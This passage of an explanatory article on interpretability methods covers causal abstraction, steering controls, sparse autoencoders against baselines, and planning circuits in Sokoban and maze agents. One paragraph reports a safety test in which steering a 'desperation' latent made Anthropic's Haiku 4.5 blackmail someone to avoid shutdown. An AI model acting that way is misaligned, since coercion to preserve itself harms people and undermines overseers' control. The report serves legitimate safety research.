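DAS tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers propose the algorithm's intermediate steps, find a map from the network's activations to those steps, and swap one step's value between two inputs. The score is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. DAS allows only linear maps, but the general theory, causal abstraction, also allows nonlinear ones.

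Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without a limit on the map, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer can lead to every possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can then carry out the algorithm that the researcher attributes to the network, by recognising the exact input from the activations, working out what the algorithm would output after the swap, and choosing activations that produce that output.

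A theorem of this kind doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, so the researchers tried to learn one. One task is to judge whether the items match in both of two pairs or in neither. With a flexible map, the algorithm that checks each pair separately scored over 80 per cent on a small network with random weights. For the sentences about Mary and John, flexible maps scored 100 per cent on language models with random weights. Flexible maps also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with fully trained models too small to learn the task.

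Training made a clear difference when the maps were simpler. The largest model tested began to learn the name task at about training step 3,000. The most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the first step, while linear maps approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model. A high DAS score is therefore informative partly because DAS is limited to linear maps.

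That limit could hide nonlinear features. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies that nobody has found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do have them. This makes linear maps a reasonable default, but researchers who search mainly with linear methods are less likely to find an exception. Whatever map they choose, they can run the same search on randomised copies of the network, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends for other methods.

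### Controls for a causal claim

A steering or ablation effect means little without a comparison direction. Random directions of the same length are a weak control, because the later layers may hardly respond to most of them. A better control is a direction with the same variance as the latent, or the direction of another latent that is as strong and as often active. In Korznikov and colleagues' causal editing test, latents that were kept near their random starting directions did as well as fully trained ones, so a useful edit may not depend on the exact direction.

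The size of the change also matters. Suppose a latent's strength ranges from 0 to 8 on ordinary inputs. If the behaviour changes steadily as researchers vary the strength within this range, the effect is relevant to normal operation. If nothing happens until the strength reaches 80, the experiment shows how the network responds to an extreme state. Grant and colleagues note that some published experiments multiply feature values by up to 15.

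Researchers can also use a latent's connections to predict which other answers should change when it is suppressed. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two latents that seemed to represent "green" and were active when a model read a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "green" to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second latent's strongest connections led to later latents for the hexadecimal codes that computers use for colours. This suggested testing it on a question asking for the hex value of green, where suppressing it changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

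This prediction is more convincing than another successful edit on the original question would have been, because the idea about hex codes could have failed. That idea also explains why the first ablation had no effect, since the latent was real and active but its label was too broad.

The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, with only one in each group affecting the answer to a given question. A language model ranked the latents by how likely they were to have the effect. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given the texts that activated each latent most. Adding information about the latents' downstream connections improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words that each latent directly promotes brought it to 0.355. Ten groups are a small sample, but the first score suggests that the usual method of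 labelling latents, by the texts that activate them most, gives little information about their effects.

A similar comparison was part of a safety test of Anthropic's model Haiku 4.5, which usually refused to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Of several latents related to desperation, only one made the model blackmail the person when strengthened. It was also the only one whose connections suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. The result shows that strengthening this latent can produce blackmail, but does not establish that the latent would cause blackmail without steering.

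*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), by Claudia Shi, David Blei and colleagues, develops statistical tests for whole circuits. The tests check whether a circuit preserves the model's performance on a task, whether removing it destroys that performance, and whether it contains unnecessary parts. Some of the tests compare the circuit with random ones. If a proposed circuit keeps 90 per cent of the performance but most random circuits of the same size keep 88, the high score is poor evidence that researchers have found the mechanism. Circuits built into artificial models by programmers met the ideal criteria, while circuits discovered in trained models by researchers met them to varying degrees.

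### Latents against simple baselines

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared SAEs with simpler methods on two Gemma models and found that SAEs were not competitive at steering the models or detecting concepts. For steering, writing an instruction in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning. For detecting concepts, methods such as taking the difference between two average activations did best. These results bear on whether SAE latents correspond to features that a network uses, because one might expect such latents to help people detect and change the network's behaviour.

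Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) tested detection more thoroughly in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 datasets. They concentrated on conditions that might favor SAEs, such as few examples, wrong labels and test data that differ from the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes also detected harmful requests better than probes built from SAE latents, and made SAEs a lower research priority.

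Some of the poor steering results came from choosing the wrong latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov (2025) separated latents that mainly reflect the input from those that affect the output. Discarding latents with little effect on the output made steering work two to three times better, and SAEs became competitive with supervised methods. The two "green" latents differ in the same way.

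A latent can score poorly on these tasks even if it corresponds to a real feature. Suppose a network has separate features for weapons, fraud and malware, and an SAE finds all three. None of these latents alone would be a good detector of "harmful requests", but a probe can combine them because it learns from labelled examples. The SAE is trained without labels, so it has no information about which category the researcher cares about. A real feature can also be useless for steering if a backup pathway compensates for the change.

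Usefulness is equally weak evidence that a feature is real. A prompt can steer a model very well without identifying anything inside it, and the patch in the three-unit example gives perfect control through the wrong pathway. Still, the results are evidence against the stronger claim that SAEs find the particular concepts people want to monitor. If they did, the latents should have helped most when labels were scarce.

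The large laboratories have also changed their priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to methods that solve practical safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic on December 3, 2026. The team had long aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable components and explain how they interact, but it now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

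Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal fewer problems, and the causes of recent misbehaviour need investigating. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult. Fewer people may therefore work on whether the components found so far are artifacts, though none of these reasons implies that they are.

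One of the newer methods can also fit a network's activations without describing them correctly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt. Lindsey reports that tools for translating activity into text now support monitoring at Anthropic but are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

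### Virtual surgery on networks

The virtual surgeries that Berger, d'Avella and colleagues performed on people have a direct equivalent in networks. Researchers change how a trained network's activity controls its output, let it learn again, and compare how fast it learns after compatible and incompatible changes.

Barbara Feulner and Claudia Clopath tried this on recurrent networks in *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* (2021), modelling Sadtler's experiment with monkeys. When the networks received accurate error signals, they could learn both kinds of change. The difference seen in monkeys appeared when the networks also had to learn to turn output errors into corrections to their own activity. Dal'Bello and colleagues' model of virtual surgery later suggested a similar cause.

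Alexandre Payeur, Amy Orsborn and Guillaume Lajoie (2023) found that gradient descent could also reproduce the monkeys' results in a simplified recurrent network, but only when the network began in a "lazy" regime, in which learning changes the connections very little. Slow learning can therefore result from the error signal or the starting weights as well as from the components. A fair test needs comparison networks that learn in the same way but have a different, known internal structure.

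No published study appears to have run this test on SAE latents, and the design doesn't transfer easily. A few muscle synergies can't produce many of the possible combinations of muscle activity. An SAE usually has more latents than the layer has dimensions, so its directions can be combined to produce any activation. Researchers would have to define an incompatible change differently, for example as one that requires a combination of active latents that never occurs on ordinary inputs.

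They would also have to match the variance of the directions. When gradient descent trains a linear output on activity with variance $\lambda$ along some principal direction, the error along that direction after $t$ steps is proportional to

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^t,$$

where $\eta$ is a small learning rate. A direction with four times the variance therefore learns about four times as fast, whether or not it represents a feature. Because SAEs favour directions that explain a lot of variance, their latents could win an unmatched comparison for this reason alone.

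In one feasible version, researchers would reward an agent for a new action whenever a chosen latent is active, and reward a copy for the same action whenever a control direction is active. The control would have the same variance as the latent and be active equally often. Researchers would freeze the layers up to the SAE and retrain the rest, since retraining everything would let the agent build new features in the earlier layers. Faster learning with the latent would suggest that the later layers can already use it more easily than other directions. Repeating the comparison in an agent with random weights would help separate the effect of training from what the observations already made easy.

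## A planning agent put through the tests

The claim that a network playing Sokoban makes plans has faced more of these tests than almost any other claim about a trained agent. In this puzzle game, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. Playing well therefore seems to require looking ahead.

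Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on levels with four boxes and four targets. They used model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent has no separate model of the game for trying out moves, and they did not program any search procedure. Their best network solved 99 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty.

This network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory is a grid that matches the board, and each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. Each update to a square's numbers depends mainly on that square and its eight neighbours, but also uses a summary of the whole board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick.

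When Guez and colleagues made trained networks wait for up to ten steps before the first move, the networks solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. More time should help an agent that is working out a plan, but this behavioural evidence doesn't show what the networks compute while they wait.

### Reading future pushes from memory

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans inside a DRC that they had trained themselves. By their definition, a planning agent has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They guessed that the agent would plan square by square, and trained linear probes to predict two properties of each square:

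- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it.

The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a square only after the game had ended.

For most squares the answer is "never", so Bush and colleagues calculated a separate F1 score for each answer and averaged the five. An always-"never" probe can't score above 0.2. These are the averages for the middle layer and for probes that received the board itself:

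| What the probe receives | Box pushes | Agent's steps |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| A 3-by-3 block of the board | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| One square of memory | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| A 3-by-3 block of memory | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The predictions, when drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. When the agent waited for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the arrows predicted its later behavior more accurately. In some examples, a route grew forward from a box and backward from a target until the two parts met. In others, two boxes had routes to the same target until one route changed.

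Bush and colleagues also built levels where an obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The agent solved at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridor length was 2, but needed three waiting steps to solve that share when the length was 14. One would expect this if a route has to grow back from the far end before it can affect the first move.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a related habit in another DRC, which sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step costs reward. A probe for box pushes had an F1 of 0.51 at the start of these circles and 0.68 at comparable moments elsewhere, so the agent tended to circle when its plan was poor. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75 per cent of the early circles.

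### How a route grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went beyond probes and worked out much of the mechanism. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers per square. Each number, taken across all squares, forms a map of the board called a channel. They inspected all 96 channels and classified 59 as path channels. A high value in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will move right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes for a square that two boxes will cross.

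The weights between path channels extend a route one square at a time. Suppose a box and its target are in the same row, with six empty squares between them. The network first marks "right" on the box's square and on the square just before the target. If each update adds one square at both ends, the two parts meet on the third update. The connections that add turns are weaker, so routes continue straight where they can. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. Where two routes leave a square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

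To test the role of the negative values, the researchers made them positive. This kept the neighbouring part of the route from fading in 85 per cent of cases for the long-range channels and 49 per cent for the short-range ones.

The account also predicted that the network could mistakenly choose a longer route over a shorter one. The researchers began with two unfinished routes for the same box in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing only its last two squares. The network chose the longer route, although the reward favours short solutions. When the longer route was missing three squares, the network chose the shorter one. The network normally finds short routes because they connect sooner, and it doesn't seem to compare their lengths.

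The second part of Bush and colleagues' definition requires the agent to evaluate its plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network assigns a value to each of several plans and picks the best, though they had low confidence in this conclusion. The 2025 study found competing routes and described the agent as a mesa-optimiser, meaning a system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. The competition removes many bad plans, but a route wins by connecting early or having strong activations, which is a cruder form of evaluation than predicting how much reward each plan will bring.

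### Fit and the missing random network

The probe scores show that the probes don't succeed only because most squares have the same answer. The scores also remain high on difficult levels, where Taufeeque and colleagues' box probe had an F1 of 0.86 and predicted over 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead. But when Bush and colleagues used a layer's entire memory to predict the agent's action a given number of steps ahead, their probes did only slightly better than probes on the board, so the agent apparently doesn't store its plan as a simple list of moves.

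Bush and colleagues repeated each probe with five random starting values, and the scores barely changed. We can learn little about the agent from this, because fitting a linear classifier of this kind has essentially one best solution.

A copy of the network with random weights would be a more useful null model, but neither group appears to have probed one. Its layers would still carry information from distant squares into each square's memory, and a probe on a single square of the board lacks that information. A fair comparison would run the random copy on the trained agent's games and use probes on the copy to predict the trained agent's moves. These probes would probably do much worse than probes on the trained network, since random weights are unlikely to compute a route around walls, but the size of the gap is unknown.

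Checkpoints from early training are a partial substitute. The probe scores rose during the first 50 million training steps, as did the number of extra levels the agent solved when it had time to wait. However, each checkpoint's probes had to predict that checkpoint's own behaviour. An agent that moves erratically early in training is harder to predict, so the scores could have risen partly because the agent's play became more regular.

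### Whether the board already contains the plan

Sokoban involves no chance, and Bush and colleagues' trained agent always takes the move it scores highest, so the first view of the board determines its entire game. Comparing probes on the network with probes on the board can therefore show only whether the network has made the plan easier to read.

It clearly has, though the table exaggerates the difference. One square of memory has received signals from everywhere, so it can hold information about the boxes and targets that a single square of the board lacks. Bush and colleagues also tried blocks of up to 7 by 7 squares, nearly the whole 8-by-8 board. The larger blocks helped the board probes much more than the memory probes, but the memory probes still did better.

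In a similar comparison in the 2025 study, features of the board alone had correlations below 0.2 with every channel. This is puzzling because those features included the targets, which some channels mainly mark.

A harder problem is that the game determines many of the pushes. If only one route leads from a box to a target, every successful player will use it, just as every successful press by the three-muscle finger falls on the same line. The probes could then be detecting the level's solution rather than the agent's plan. Taufeeque and colleagues computed optimal solutions for their levels with a conventional search program. Checking how well those solutions predict the agent's pushes would show how much of the probes' success the task can explain.

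The agent may not need to remember a plan on easy levels. To select difficult levels, Guez and colleagues trained a small DRC whose memory they cleared before every move, and it still solved around 95 per cent of the easy levels. Bush and colleagues trained and tested their probes on levels from the same easy set.

The best evidence that memory matters comes from medium-difficulty levels. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what selected channels had stored earlier and let the network recompute their values from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Even when they erased only 37 path channels, chosen at random, the share fell by 41.3 per cent. The agent therefore doesn't work everything out afresh at each step. The result doesn't show what the erased memory contained, so the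 evidence that it contained routes has to come from the probes, the weights and the interventions.

### Other networks, same grid

Four more networks, trained from different random starting values, developed the same kinds of channels. An automatic method found between 28 and 38 channels for box or agent movement in each of the five networks. Its labels for these channels in the original network matched the manual ones only imperfectly, with an F1 of 0.74. But all five networks had the connections that extend routes, and most showed clear suppression between directions, so an accident of one training run can't explain the result.

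Bush and colleagues found similar plans in DRCs of other shapes and, more tentatively, in a network without recurrent memory. Their main agent differed from the one Taufeeque and colleagues studied in training time and in how it received the board. The studies are not fully independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote all three.

All of these networks also process the board as a grid, with each square mainly influencing its neighbours. Storing a direction on every square is a natural way for such a network to represent a plan, so the shared architecture and the game may explain why the same components recur. A network without a grid might represent its plans differently.

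### Interventions that supply part of the plan

Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. To make it take the long one, they added the probe's "never" direction to the memory of squares on the short route at every step. They also added an arrow to the first square of the long route until the agent or the box had passed it. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The controls used random directions of similar length.

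| Layer | Agent's path: probe | Agent's path: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the five random directions varied widely around their averages, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Some random directions evidently steer the agent quite well, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can deter the agent from taking it. The probe directions did much better in most cases, so disturbance alone probably doesn't explain their success.

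However, the researchers supplied part of the plan. Their edits marked which route to avoid and where to begin the other one, and they kept repeating the "never" edits that marked the route to avoid. These may work like an imaginary wall, so that the agent finds the only remaining route as it would on a new board. Without the "never" edits, success fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's route, so the evidence that an arrow can start a plan is stronger for boxes.

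In another experiment, Bush and colleagues used 200 levels in which the agent always blocked a corridor with its first push unless it had time to wait. They added one arrow at the corridor's entrance, meaning that the agent would later step into the corridor. The arrow contained no instruction about the box, but adding it in the middle layer was highly successful at making the agent push the box out of the way and solve the level. The network must have combined the arrow with information of its own, so it is harder to attribute the result to the researchers supplying the answer.

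Interventions are less reliable in ordinary difficult levels. Taufeeque and colleagues' box probe produced the requested change in 49.3 per cent of cases, and at least one of three alternative directions worked in 82.5 per cent. The corresponding figures for the agent's own steps were only 7.1 and 20.7 per cent. When the researchers stopped pushing the agent towards a worse plan, it usually returned to a better one. Either a planner that corrects bad plans or a network that keeps the real plan somewhere else would behave this way.

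By the more generous criterion, editing the path channels directly worked in 86.3 per cent of cases for boxes and 53.2 per cent for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes are "predictive, not causal", because probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The large improvement for the agent's steps supports this, but the small improvement for boxes is within the margin of error.

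The highest score, 99.7 per cent, came from channels that store only the next move. Editing them is almost the same as choosing the move for the agent, so a high success rate alone is not evidence of a plan. There is stronger evidence for the path channels because their weights show how they influence one another and eventually the next move. This also makes a dormant pathway like the one in GPT-2 a less likely explanation.

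### Two histories, one board

Bush and colleagues sometimes removed a wall during play, which opened a shorter route for a box. In three of their five examples the agent switched to the shorter route, and in two it kept its old plan. Those two plans could not have come from the current board, which favoured the other route. But five chosen examples are too few to show how strongly stored plans guide the agent.

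A controlled version would use levels with two equally long routes for one box, left and right. In run A, a wall blocks the right route, and in run B, a wall blocks the left. After five waiting steps, the experimenter removes the wall in both runs, so the boards become identical. A probe that receives only the current board would then give the same output in both runs. If the agent stores a plan, probes on its memory should decode the left route in run A and the right route in run B, and the agent should take the decoded route in each run.

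The experimenter would then repeat the runs and swap the path channels between them only once, just after the walls disappear. In each run, the agent should then take the route from the other run. As a control, the experimenter would swap the other 37 channels instead. The inserted values would come from the agent's own activity, so the experimenter wouldn't have to write arrows into its memory, although the mixture of original and inserted values could still be unusual.

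Two results would count against the claim. If the agent took the same route in both runs once the walls were gone, it would be relying on its current view rather than a stored plan, because an agent with a stored plan would have no reason to abandon a route that is still as good as the other. If the agent took different routes, but swapping the path channels changed its route no more often than swapping the other channels, the path channels would only be recording a decision that the network stores elsewhere.

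### A maze-solving agent with less evidence

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that moves a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. They recorded a layer's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector while the network ran, the network ignored the cheese.

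At the position where they recorded the vector, this result follows from arithmetic:

$$h_{\mathrm{cheese}} - (h_{\mathrm{cheese}} - h_{\mathrm{empty}}) = h_{\mathrm{empty}}.$$

If the later layers depend only on this layer, they must behave exactly as if there were no cheese. The informative test is whether the vector also works in other mazes. A vector from one maze worked in another with different walls and the cheese in the same place, but it generally transferred only when the cheese was within about two tiles of its original position. The vector therefore seems to encode cheese at a particular place, and subtracting it may hide the cheese from the network without changing any goal.

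A second vector came from comparing two versions of a maze, one with an open path to the top right corner and one without. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards that corner, and often worked in other mazes too. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how important it is to reach the corner, but a signal that a path exists could have the same effect.

| Test | Sokoban plans | What remains possible | Cheese vector |
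|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | Box probes score 0.93 from one square of memory and 0.52 from a 3-by-3 block of the board | The probes find pushes that any good player would make | At its original position, the match with an empty maze is guaranteed |
| Null model | Probe directions steer the agent in 56 to 99% of levels, random ones in 4 to 34% | Probes on a random network might also score well | Vectors for cheese more than about two tiles away fail, which is a partial control |
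| Constraint confound | Erasing stored path channels cuts success by 58%, other channels by 10% | The erased memory holds something besides routes | Transfer between mazes rules out the walls, but not the sight of the cheese |
| Reproducibility | Five networks develop similar channels | The grid architecture and the game favour this solution | The transfer test uses one network |
| Intervention | One arrow can lead the agent to solve a level it otherwise fails | Repeated edits supply part of the plan | Subtraction may only hide the cheese |
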